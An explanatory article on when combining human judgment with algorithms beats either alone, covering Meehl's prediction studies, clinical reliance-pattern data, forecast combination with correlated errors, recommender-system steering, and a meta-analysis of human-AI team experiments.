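# Combining human judgment with algorithms: when people add value, and how controls such as "show fewer like this" let them steer

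## What people and algorithms each contribute, and four ways to combine them

Hospitals, courts, banks and video platforms use software that turns data about a case into a prediction or a decision, and most of them keep people involved. For example, a doctor may read a scan alongside a program's suggestion, or a viewer may click "Not interested" under a video. An automated system has a *human in the loop* if a person's input can change its individual outputs or decisions. Being present is not enough, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on automated research, warns against keeping a human only "ceremonially" in the loop. Whether the person improves the result depends on what information they have that the algorithm lacks, and on whether the design lets them use it to change the outcome.

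### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

The classic comparison of human judgment with formulas is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. He compared experienced clinicians' predictions of what someone will do with those of a formula based on how often similar people did it in the past. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) shows how narrow Meehl's comparison was. The question must have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole. The clinician and the formula must use the same machine-readable information, and they are judged by their average performance over many cases. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

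The earliest study that Meehl found concerned parole in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the points. Of 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then compared his scores with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. One psychiatrist was right about 85 percent of the men expected to keep parole and 30 percent of those expected to violate it. The other was right about 80 and 51 percent. With a cutoff of ten points, Burgess's method was right about 86 and 51 percent. It was therefore about as accurate as the better psychiatrist on each count, even though it classified every man and the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

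Later tallies look much the same. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, which Recht summarises, covered 136 such comparisons. The formula led by at least five percentage points in 46 percent of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48 percent, and the clinician clearly won in fewer than 6 percent. Near-ties were about as common as wins for the formula, so its record is impressive because it rarely lost.

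Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition. Suppose we score each prediction once the outcome is known, then average the scores over everyone. Nothing in the file distinguishes people with identical data, so the best anyone can do from the file is to make the same prediction for all of them, chosen to suit the group's rate. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 70 of them will keep parole. Predicting "keeps parole" for all of them gives 70 correct answers. A clinician who picks out 30 as likely violators, with only the file to go on, can expect about 58 (0.7 × 70 plus 0.3 × 30). The argument assumes that the future resembles the past. Recht calls the general phenomenon "metrical determinism", meaning that the rules of evaluation implicitly determine which procedure is best.

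To beat the formula, then, the clinician needs something that is not in the file or that the formula does not use. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg cuts the estimate to nearly zero, while the formula still gives 90 percent. Meehl accepted that clinicians may spot such cases. He insisted only that the average include their record at spotting them, since a clinician who finds exceptions too readily will also wrongly overrule the formula in many cases. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) restates the idea as the condition that, with some probability above zero, the human is right where the algorithm is wrong. This condition is weak because it does not specify how often such cases occur or whether anyone recognises them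 in time.

As computers read more, fewer facts like the broken leg are also known only to people. In 1986 Meehl remarked that machines barely recognised printed characters. Today, Recht notes, large language models can process detailed electronic health records. If a nurse has typed the fracture into Glotz's record, an algorithm can use it. People have a lasting advantage in knowing things nobody has written down and in judging what they mean.

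### Where the differences come from

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace useful differences between people and algorithms to two sources, information and capability. A radiologist can get information by talking to the patient, while an image model has only the pixels of the scan. A driving assistance system, in turn, may use laser measurements that the driver never sees. Capability is what each can do with the same information. People can take on a new task after a few trials and reason from a general understanding of the physical and social world. Algorithms need far more examples, but they process large amounts of data quickly and detect variations too small for people to notice. Glotz's leg involves both information and capability, because predicting his evening requires knowing about the fracture and understanding how it affects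 going out.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) relays a taxonomy that includes two further differences: the person and the model may pursue different objectives, or may be able to produce different kinds of output. It also gives the practical advice to name the concrete difference before expecting any benefit from a combination. Sometimes the two differ little. A scientist and a model that rely on the same literature and the same conventional assumptions will tend to make the same mistakes, a risk raised in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, so a second opinion from one on the other's work is worth much less than it appears.

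### Two yardsticks

*Complementarity* means the person and the algorithm together do better than either alone. *Augmentation* means the person does better with the algorithm than without it, even if the algorithm alone would do better still.

Suppose a person judges 70 percent of cases correctly, an algorithm 80 percent, and the two together 76 percent. This is augmentation, because the pair does six percentage points better than the person alone, but it is not complementarity, because the pair does four points worse than the algorithm alone. Over 1,000 cases, the pair gets 40 fewer right than the algorithm would. The pair can pass 80 percent only if the person corrects some of the 200 cases that the algorithm gets wrong.

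*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property. A team has it when its average error on a task is lower than that of either the human or the AI alone. An exchange between the human and the AI can lead the team to an answer that neither had first proposed.

Both results occur in practice, even with the same set-up. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites an experiment that used one interface, one pool of participants and an algorithm with 73 percent accuracy for several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the algorithm. People classifying images of birds were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the algorithm. The algorithm helped people in both tasks, but the combination was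 more accurate than the algorithm alone only for the birds. The hotel-review result is closer to the average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, however, the combination did worse on average than whichever was better, the people or the AI.

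The right measure of a team's performance depends on whether the algorithm could be used alone. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible measure. If the algorithm could be used alone, a team that is less accurate than the algorithm needs a justification other than accuracy, such as accountability.

### Four arrangements

Most combinations fall under one of four arrangements, which differ in the order of moves and in what each side gets to see.

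| Arrangement | Who acts first | Who has the last word | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing cases | The algorithm, which sorts them | Whoever receives the case | The case, often with nothing added |
| Advising a person who decides | The algorithm, or the person where the design asks for a first opinion | The person | A recommendation, sometimes with a confidence level or an explanation |
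| Reviewing automated decisions | The algorithm | The reviewer, for the decisions that reach one | A finished decision and its record; sometimes a correction in return |
| Steering by a user | The recommender, which fills the feed | The recommender, over what appears next | Items in one direction; behaviour, clicks and settings in the other |

The usual way to divide cases is *deferral*, a rule by which the algorithm passes some cases to a person and decides the rest itself. Campagner and colleagues stress that only one of them then judges each case, so nobody has to reconcile two opinions. But the algorithm must sort the cases using the data it has. Glotz's Friday looks like any other Friday in those data, so the algorithm would probably keep the case and get it wrong. A designer can also split the work in advance by subtask instead of by case, but only 3 of the more than 100 experiments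 in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues tried this.

Researchers have mostly studied advice, in which an algorithm gives input and a human makes the final decision. Over 95 percent of the systems in that review worked this way. A person who sees the broken leg can depart from the recommendation immediately, which is called an *override*. But people can also override good advice, and the arrangement itself gives them no way to tell whether they are correcting the algorithm or making a mistake.

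A reviewer starts from a worse position than an adviser's client, because the decision has already been made and stands unless someone finds a reason to change it. Reviewers often see only a sample of cases, or those that somebody has appealed. Content moderation on large platforms works partly this way, with human and machine steps from writing policy through enforcement to appeals. To correct for a fact the algorithm missed, such as a broken leg, the reviewer has to learn of it, perhaps from the person the decision affects, and have the time and authority to act on it.

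Steering differs from the other ways of combining people and algorithms. The user of a video site or social network gives the software evidence or instructions, rather than approving each item before it appears. The software may or may not give this input much weight in later selections. Understanding what an instruction can change requires knowing how the software selects items.

### How a recommender system chooses

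A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) describes a simplified design that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules, leaving a pool that can run to billions. A fast and rather crude step called candidate generation cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand items that might suit the user. A slower model then scores each candidate, largely by predicting how the user will react to it. Many systems finish with a re-ranking step that compares the top items with one another, for instance to keep a single topic from filling the screen.

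The score is typically a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × P(reaction 1) + *w*₂ × P(reaction 2) + … + other signals

where each P is a predicted probability and the designers choose the weights *w*. With invented numbers, let a full viewing carry a weight of 1, a share 5, and a "Not interested" click −20. A video with predicted probabilities of 30, 2 and 1 percent scores 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.20. If the user's past clicks push the last probability from 1 to 2 percent, the score drops to zero and the video sinks down the list.

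Real feeds, such as the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter), follow this outline. In the code X has published, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from a wider search, a model predicts the probability of various kinds of engagement with each post, and a weighted combination of those probabilities gives the final score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* reports that Twitter's earlier published formula gave a high weight to the predicted probability of negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet". Platforms often change such weights, so this finding applies only to that feed at that time.

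The predictions draw on two kinds of evidence about the user. An *implicit signal* is behaviour from which the recommender infers interest, such as watching a video to the end or skipping it. An *explicit signal* is a deliberate statement of preference, such as a like or a "Not interested" click. Users produce implicit signals just by using the service, often without meaning to communicate anything. Explicit signals take a little effort, but they can convey preferences that behaviour doesn't show. For example, someone may watch a whole clip and still not want to see another like it.

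### Outcomes to check and preferences to ask about

A diagnosis is right or wrong regardless of what the doctor thinks. A laboratory test or the later course of the illness can show which, and where neither does, researchers rely on expert consensus. A figure such as "70 percent right" has meaning because diagnoses can be checked in these ways. Some outcomes can't be checked. A parole board, for example, never learns how the prisoners it refused to release would have behaved outside. Hemmer and colleagues report from earlier research that people's ability to rely on an algorithm to the right degree depends partly on whether they can verify decisions afterwards.

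Users know whether they want more cooking videos before a recommender does. No laboratory test can settle the question, and the recommender has only indirect evidence. Platforms use *engagement*, which Stray and colleagues define as a set of ordinary user behaviours that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or others. They add that ranking by engagement may or may not produce that value, which is why many systems also use other signals.

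Recht's point about evaluation applies to recommender feeds. If a platform judges its ranking by viewing time, the best ranking is the one that produces the most of it. A "Not interested" click then matters only to the extent that it improves the forecast of viewing time, unless the designers give the click its own weight. The recommender could predict a user's behaviour better than the user could and still serve a feed the user does not want.

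Users can be wrong about what is good for them. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer an eating disorder should go against a user's expressed wish to see dieting videos, if research indicates that such videos harm people with the condition. Deciding when to follow a stated preference is hard, and the question arises only once the platform knows the preference. Preferences also make steering harder to measure than diagnosis, where researchers can count correct answers. Researchers who study steering have to ask users what they wanted, or set a preference in advance and check whether the feed moves towards it.

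## The conditions under which a combination beats both parts

When the right answer eventually becomes known, as with most diagnoses, researchers can test for complementarity by counting cases according to whether the person's first judgment, the algorithm's output, and the final decision were right. Campagner and colleagues record these three results as digits, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and call each combination a *reliance pattern*. In pattern 101, for example, the person starts out right, the algorithm is wrong, and the person keeps the right answer. In pattern 100, the person starts out right but follows the algorithm's wrong advice, which is called *automation bias*.

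The table gives the counts from two of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. In one, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, and in the other, endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips. In both studies, the doctors gave a first diagnosis alone, saw the algorithm's answer, and then made a final decision.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
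|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the person switched to a wrong answer | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | The person rightly overrode the algorithm | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | The person followed wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | The person accepted a correction | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | The person wrongly overrode the algorithm | 238 | 251 |
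| 001 | Both were wrong, but the person switched to the right answer | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 | 1,126 |

### Counting the right decisions

Take the comparison with the algorithm first. The team and the algorithm are both right in patterns 111 and 011 and both wrong in 000 and 100, so these make no difference. The team gains on the algorithm in 101 and 001 and loses to it in 010 and 110. Against the person's first judgments, the team gains in 011 and 001 and loses in 100 and 110. Complementarity requires a net gain in both comparisons. Campagner and colleagues' Theorem 4 is equivalent to this pair of conditions, with the gains on the left and the losses on the right:

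Against the algorithm: Pr(101) + Pr(001) > Pr(010) + Pr(110)

Against the person: Pr(011) + Pr(001) > Pr(100) + Pr(110)

In patterns 001 and 110, the person abandons an answer that matched the algorithm's. If the person never does that, both terms are zero and two simpler conditions remain. *Human Correction*, Pr(101) > Pr(010), means that good overrides outnumber bad ones. *Algorithmic Correction*, Pr(011) > Pr(100), means that when the person switches to the algorithm's answer, the change is more often right than wrong. A team that beats the more accurate of the two also beats the other, so only one condition needs checking. It is Human Correction if the algorithm is more accurate, and Algorithmic Correction if the person is.

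In the knee study, the algorithm was right in 80 percent of 1,548 decisions and the radiologists' first judgments in 76 percent. The radiologists made 202 good overrides and 238 bad ones, a net loss of 36 right answers compared with the algorithm alone. They also changed 11 answers that both had right to wrong ones and corrected one that both had wrong, a net loss of ten more. The final decisions therefore included 46 fewer right answers than the algorithm's own and were right 77 percent of the time.

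The endoscopists started with an accuracy of 77 percent, against 73 percent for their algorithm. They were right to override the algorithm 954 times and wrong to do so 251 times. Because they were more accurate than the algorithm, the team could beat both only if they also gained from its advice. They were right to defer to it 827 times and wrong to do so 540 times. They also gained a net 72 right answers by changing answers on which they and the algorithm had agreed. The team reached 80 percent, higher than either alone.

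These conditions come from counting right and wrong answers, so they hold for any set of yes-or-no decisions. A hospital can use them afterwards to see why a combination failed, but a radiologist looking at a scan doesn't know whether her next override will correct the algorithm's mistake (101) or replace its correct answer with a wrong one (010).

### Seven clinical studies

| Study | Person first | Algorithm | Final decision | Good and bad overrides | Type of AI |
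|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 and 238 | Simulated |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 and 102 | Simulated |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 and 9 | Real |
| Endoscopy, bleeding potential | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 and 649 | Simulated |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 and 350 | Simulated |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 and 345 | Simulated |
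| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 and 251 | Real |

All seven studies showed augmentation, since the final decisions were more accurate than the doctors' first judgments. Only the studies of spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions reached complementarity. In each of those three, the doctors alone were at least slightly more accurate than the algorithm. Both studies that used a real AI tool are among the three, but two studies are too few to support a rule. The other five studies used a simulated AI, which may make mistakes on different cases than a working system would, and complementarity depends on which cases the AI gets wrong.

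Campagner and colleagues explain the four failures by a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it. Judging by their own counts, however, the teams failed mainly because doctors rejected good advice. When the doctors in those four studies were right and the algorithm was wrong, they kept their answer about 85 to 91 percent of the time, so they usually did correct it. But they also kept their answer 59 to 84 percent of the time when they were wrong and the algorithm was right, compared with 19 percent in the X-ray study and 23 percent in the colorectal study. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the algorithm's may have made them more stubborn, and people who see the algorithm's answer first could well have the opposite problem of accepting bad advice.

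The ulcerative colitis result is weaker than it looks. Out of 4,336 answers, the doctors' final decisions included 70 more correct ones than their first judgments. But 37 of that gain came from cases where the doctor had agreed with the algorithm and then changed the answer. A second look at the same video might have produced those changes without any algorithm.

### Why a fixed amount of trust fails

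The knee radiologists disagreed with the algorithm 507 times. It was right in 284 of those cases and they were right in 223. If they had tossed a coin to choose between the two answers in each case, they could have expected about 254 right answers, fewer than the 284 from always accepting the algorithm's. Overriding the algorithm in any other fixed share of cases, picked at random, would also give an expected result between 223 and 284. To do better than 284, they had to be more than 1.27 times as likely (284 divided by 223) to keep their own answer when they were right as when they were wrong, but they were 1.08 times as likely.

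Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove a general version. They sort cases into types and give the person and the algorithm an average error on each type. The combination's error on a type is a weighted average of the two. If the weight is the same for every type, the overall error is the same weighted average of the two overall errors, so it can't be lower than both. The combination also can't beat both if one party is at least as good as the other on every type.

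In the worked example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The records are split evenly between the two types, and each entry is an average error in grades.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on the doctor | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A constant weight of 0.5 would have given an error of 0.625. The doctor reaches 0.45 with the same average weight by leaning on the algorithm for type 1 and on herself for type 2. For an algorithm that is better on average, the exact condition is:

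(*h* − *a*) × E[*w*] < Cov(*w*, δₐ − δₕ)

Here *h* and *a* are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, *w* is the weight on the person, and δₐ and δₕ measure how far each one's error on a given type exceeds its own average. The left side is the error added by giving weight to whichever is worse on average. The right side is large when the person gets more weight on the types that suit her. In the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side, the covariance, is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is the improvement over the algorithm alone.

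A combination can do worse than the algorithm alone even when the doctor relies more on the algorithm for the type where it is more accurate. In another of their examples, the weights and overall averages are unchanged, but the doctor's errors on the two types are 1 and 0.5 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. The covariance falls to 0.1, and the combination's error is about 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's. If the doctor instead relies more on the algorithm where it is less accurate, at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combination's error rises to 0.79, worse than either alone.

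Donahue and colleagues show that, in this model, a combination that beats both the person and the algorithm on average must do worse than the person alone on at least one type of case. In the example, patients of type 2 did better with the doctor alone, at 0.35, than with the combination, at 0.46. If the combination improved on the person for every type, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on every type, and then no combination could beat the algorithm. If the losing type happens to coincide with an ethnic group or a sex, the average improves while that group gets worse results than it would from the person alone.

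### Confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that following the person or the algorithm, whichever is more confident in a given case, can produce worse decisions than relying on one of them alone. This can happen even when both state calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all the cases to which each gives 70 percent, 70 percent turn out positive.

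In an invented example, a clinic has 17 patients, 14 of them ill. The doctor is certain about 12 of the ill patients but can't tell the other two from the three who are healthy, so she gives all five a 40 percent chance of illness. She is calibrated, because two of the five are ill. The algorithm gives the two ill patients she can't identify a 100 percent chance and everyone else 80 percent. It is calibrated too, because 12 of those 15 are ill. If we round each probability to a yes or a no, the doctor misses two ill patients and gets 15 right, while the algorithm wrongly flags the three healthy patients and gets 14 right.

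Another rule is to follow whichever of the two is more confident. For the three healthy patients, 80 percent is further from an even chance than 40 percent, so the rule wrongly declares them ill. It gets the other 14 patients right, one fewer than the doctor. If we add a second clinic where the doctor and the algorithm swap roles, the rule gets 28 of the 34 patients right, which is worse than the 29 that the doctor and the algorithm each get alone.

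The proof generalises this construction to any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. If the rule sometimes departs from the doctor's answer, one can construct a clinic in which those departures are mistakes. The same can be done for departures from the algorithm's answer. Pooling the two clinics gives a population in which the rule does worse than both the doctor and the algorithm. A rule is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as the less accurate party only if it always follows the same party, apart from one exception.

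The exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent, which is always safe to follow. A hospital could therefore let the algorithm decide and have the doctor step in only for obvious errors, or let the doctor decide and have the algorithm step in. Meehl's broken leg, which made a usually reliable formula wrong about what one man would do on Friday, is close to this. A probability of 95 percent doesn't qualify, because it is an average over many cases and may be badly off in the ones where the other party disagrees. The exception also assumes that people who feel certain are right, which no theorem can guarantee.

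The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible population, but a given rule may still work well in a given hospital. Peng and colleagues identify two things that help. One is independence, as when jurors who are each right more often than not take a majority vote. A doctor and an algorithm that read the same scan may not be independent. The other is a record of both sets of past predictions and the outcomes. In the invented clinics, the combination of 40 and 80 percent occurs only for healthy patients, so anyone who had seen enough past results would learn to read it as "healthy" and get all 34 right.

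Real records can be much less informative. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 test items, many of them about whether an AI system's output or plan was safe or honest. Votes among three people were right on 62.5 percent of the items, and an AI model was right on 65.3 percent. Only the people were right on 12.7 percent, and only the model on 15.5 percent. Always choosing the better answer would have scored 78.0 percent. The researchers tried to choose between the answers using confidence scores, with rules fitted to past items. Across 260 configurations, the best rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points *below* the better single source. The people could have corrected some of the model's errors, but confidence was a poor guide to which ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one,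 the right answer had the higher stated confidence only about 73 percent of the time for one of the two models tested and 68 percent for the other, compared with 50 percent by chance.

### When errors move together

Errors in numerical forecasts can cancel in a way that errors in yes-or-no answers can't. If one forecast is too high and the other too low, even an average with fixed weights may be closer to the truth than either. This doesn't contradict Donahue and colleagues, because their model blends only the sizes of the errors, which can't cancel.

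How much cancels depends on the correlation between the errors, ρ. Suppose neither forecast is biased, the algorithm's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the person's 1.5. With weight *w* on the person, the variance of the combined error is:

1.5²*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 2 × 1.5ρ*w*(1 − *w*)

Suppose an algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 1, a person's have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the correlation between them is ρ. The combined error has the smallest standard deviation when the person's forecast gets a weight of *w* = (1 − 1.5ρ) / (3.25 − 3ρ) and the algorithm's gets the rest. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces this way of choosing weights to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. If the errors are uncorrelated, the person should get a weight of about 31 percent, and the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.83. At a correlation of 0.5, the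 weight drops to 14 percent and the standard deviation rises to 0.98, hardly better than the algorithm alone. The weight reaches zero at a correlation of 0.67. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) gives the general formula for this threshold, which is the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger.

When the algorithm is one point too high, the person is on average 1.5ρ points too high. If ρ is above the threshold of 0.67, that is more than one point, so moving towards the person's forecast usually means moving away from the truth. The formula then gives the person a negative weight, which shifts the combined forecast from the algorithm's away from the person's. This can reduce the error in theory, but *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that anyone using negative weights needs an accurate figure for the correlation. Plain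 averaging has a stricter limit than the best weight, and with these two forecasters it beats the algorithm only if the correlation is below 0.25.

Most people who consult an AI model don't know the correlation, or even how accurate the model is on their kind of question. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can be sure of gaining from the model's forecasts. Their yardstick is the person alone, so in the terms used here they study augmentation. If the person knew exactly how both sets of forecasts related to the truth, any new information in the model's would help. Without that knowledge, two conditions are enough for a guaranteed gain: the model's forecasts track the truth to at least some known degree, and its errors have no positive correlation with the person's. If the errors may be positively correlated, a guarantee is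 possible only when:

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise)

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person thinks possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth. The more the errors covary, the better the model or the worse the person has to be. Someone who relies on the model under those conditions is moving towards letting it replace her judgment.

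Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a benchmark with 7,383 human forecasts on questions from prediction markets and data series. It was 0.216 on 43 social science survey experiments, where people and models had predicted the size of the effects. They also tried prompting the model to think differently, for instance by arguing against the obvious view. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative.

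The way the paper scaled or scored the forecasts may account for part of the ForecastBench correlation. The raw mean squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model, both well above the 0.25 that a forecaster would score by answering "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question. Shi and colleagues found a weaker correlation on their items, 0.41 between people's mistakes and a model's, compared with 0.60 between the mistakes of two models from different companies. A human second opinion therefore offered more potential corrections than a second model did.

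### Why the more accurate algorithm can be the less useful partner

A hospital that chooses between two algorithms will usually compare how accurate each is by itself. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that this is the wrong comparison if a doctor will be using the algorithm. They define the value of a piece of information, *v*, as the amount by which it lowers the expected cost of errors when someone makes the best possible use of it. Let H be what the person knows and A what the algorithm provides. The algorithm's *marginal value* to the person is then:

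*v*(A|H) = *v*(A,H) − *v*(H)

The value an algorithm adds to a person's judgment is the value of having both minus the value of what the person had already. It can be far larger than the algorithm's value alone. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the algorithm each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people, and their errors are independent. After one positive flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5 percent, too low to justify a risky treatment, so neither flag alone changes what the doctor does. After two positive flags, the chance is 83.1 percent, high enough to justify treatment, so the two sources are worth a lot together even though each is worth almost nothing alone.

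A very accurate algorithm can also have a marginal value close to zero. Suppose a doctor has five clues to a patient's condition, and all clues to it are equally informative and independent of one another. Algorithm X uses six clues, including the doctor's five. Algorithm Y uses three, none of which the doctor has. *Information overlap*, the share of the algorithm's information that the person already has, is five sixths for X and zero for Y. X is more accurate alone because it uses twice as many clues, but it adds only one clue to the doctor's five, while Y adds three.

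In Amin and colleagues' model, if each clue carries as much information as the doctor's background knowledge of the condition, the expected squared error is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clues. The doctor's error alone is 0.167, X's is 0.143 and Y's is 0.250. The doctor's error falls to 0.143 with X and to 0.111 with Y. The marginal value is therefore 0.024 for X and 0.056 for Y, so Y is more than twice as useful to her even though it is less accurate alone.

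Swapping the letters gives *v*(H|A), the value of the person to the algorithm. Complementarity requires both values to be positive, as they are with Y. X helps the doctor a little, but she adds nothing to it because it already has all of her clues, so the hospital would get the same accuracy by using X alone.

In Byun and Wilder's survey-experiment data, the prompt that made the model's own forecasts least accurate produced the most accurate combination. This prompt, which asked for contrarian reasoning, raised the model's mean squared error to 0.0351 but turned the correlation negative, and the combined error was 0.00490. The prompt that made the model's forecasts most accurate, with an error of 0.0185, gave a combined error of 0.00519. Even the best combination was only slightly more accurate than people's forecasts alone, which had an error of 0.00524 after statistical adjustment.

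In Amin and colleagues' model, if the overlap stays the same, a more accurate algorithm always has a higher marginal value for someone who uses it perfectly. They also argue that the overlap will stay roughly the same from one generation of a model to the next, as long as each draws on the same pool of information. The overlap changes when the pool does, for example when a hospital starts to record what nurses notice at the bedside, or when doctors spend their time on different things. The marginal value is the most a person can gain from the algorithm. People gain less when they count shared evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect, and if the neglect is severe enough, even an informative algorithm can leave them worse off than they were without it.

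## What experiments comparing people, algorithms and teams have found

Experiments can show how often people and algorithms meet these conditions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

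### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues registered their criteria in advance and searched three research databases, which returned 5,126 papers. Of these, 74 met the criteria, and they contained 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several versions of a task or measured performance in more than one way, so the researchers pooled 370 results.

The results came in different units, such as accuracy, error and ratings of quality. To average them, the researchers converted each one to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

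*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of participants' scores

A further correction offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, people with the algorithm were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone and four points less accurate than the algorithm alone. If the participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the combination would have a *g* of 1.4 against people alone and −0.4 against the algorithm. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

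The table gives the pooled results, with 95 percent intervals for the comparison that tests complementarity.

| Results pooled | Number | Against the better of the two alone | Against people alone | Against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creating | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 | 1.07 |
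| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 | 2.20 |

On average, the algorithms helped people (0.64, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.74), but the combination did worse than whichever party was better alone, which was the person in 121 of the 370 results. Teams did slightly better on average than the AI alone, although the interval for the difference, −0.03 to 0.62, includes zero. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), nevertheless reported that teams did not surpass AI systems working alone.

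The average result is a poor guide to how any single system will perform. The researchers estimate that almost 98 percent of the variation between results comes from something other than sampling error. The combination beat both the person alone and the algorithm alone in 140 of the 315 results that scored decisions by accuracy, or 44 percent, though some of those wins will have been due to chance.

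### Who was better alone

Combining people with an AI gave better results than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. The seven clinical studies showed the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The participants who looked for fake reviews were right little more than half the time, so they had little basis for deciding when the algorithm was wrong. In the bird task, where the combination beat both, people were more accurate than the algorithm on their own.

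A simpler explanation would account for part of this pattern. People made the final decision in nearly all these systems, and people tend to keep some of their own answers whatever the advice. This hurts the results a lot when the algorithm is much better than the person, and little when it is worse. The experiments can't separate the two explanations because researchers didn't randomly assign how good participants were at a task.

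### Deciding and creating

A deciding task requires choosing among options or giving a number, while a creating task requires an open response, such as a text or an image. Combinations did better on creating tasks than on deciding tasks, and the difference was statistically significant. But the gain for creating tasks comes from only 34 results, and its confidence interval includes zero, so it only weakly supports MIT Sloan's statement that in many creative tasks the collaborations were often better than either party alone.

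Vaccaro and colleagues think creating tasks suit combinations of people and AI because they mix parts that need human insight with routine parts, such as filling in boilerplate, that an AI does well. Some of the apparent advantage of creating tasks may also come from the weakness of the models. In these tasks the combination beat the AI by 1.07 and people by only 0.52, so the AI was probably weaker than people on average, whereas in deciding tasks it was probably stronger. If weak models explain part of the advantage, it should shrink as models get better at writing and drawing.

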